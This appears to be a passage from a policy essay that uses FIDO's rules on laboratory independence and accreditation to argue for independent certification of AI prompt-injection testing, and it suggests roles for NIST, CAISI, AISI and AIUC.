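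The FIDO Alliance (2019) has rules to keep laboratories independent. A vendor may not own a laboratory unless FIDO agrees beforehand. The laboratory may not evaluate a product it helped to design, although it may help the vendor find faults before the official test. It must also disclose what share of its revenue comes from each of its ten largest vendor customers, because a laboratory that depends on one vendor has a reason to please that vendor.

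Laboratories also have to prove that they can do the work. The FIDO Alliance's *Laboratory Accreditation Process* requires them to meet ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, and requires their testers to take a course and pass an exam. A laboratory's accreditation also expires. NIST's *Certificate of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026) covers biometric testing by iBeta from 24 August 2026 to 30 September 2027.

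The separation isn't complete, since FIDO both writes the rules and issues the certificates. Vendors also help edit the rules, and the editors of the 2025 rulebook include people from Amazon and from iProov, which sells face verification. Companies that know the technology make useful editors, but they also have an interest in a standard their products can meet. At least a vendor can't adjust the rules for one product after seeing its results.

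AI testing combines jobs that FIDO keeps apart. Developers usually choose the tests reported in their own system cards, and Gray Swan sells protection against the attacks that its benchmark measures. AIUC advises customers before it tests them.

Hiring an outsider isn't enough to fix this, because a certificate also needs an assessment that uses independent methods. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, distinguishes this kind of assessment from one that checks how a developer carried out its own tests. An outsider who only checked the developer's tests could confirm that no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios without ever trying a new attack.

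No existing body could do all of this now, but existing organizations could divide most of the work. An international group such as the one behind ISO/IEC 30107 could write the test method, and security companies could run the tests on products they hadn't helped to protect. NIST already accredits laboratories for biometric testing and houses CAISI, so it could develop accreditation for prompt injection testing. AISI and CAISI, which already hold Gray Swan's competition attacks, could keep the shared secret scenarios.

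An industry body like FIDO or an existing scheme such as AIUC-1 could issue the certificate. AIUC would have to hand the testing to laboratories that don't advise its customers, and print the attack rates on the certificate. Developers would also have to accept a certifier that can withdraw a certificate from a product already on sale.
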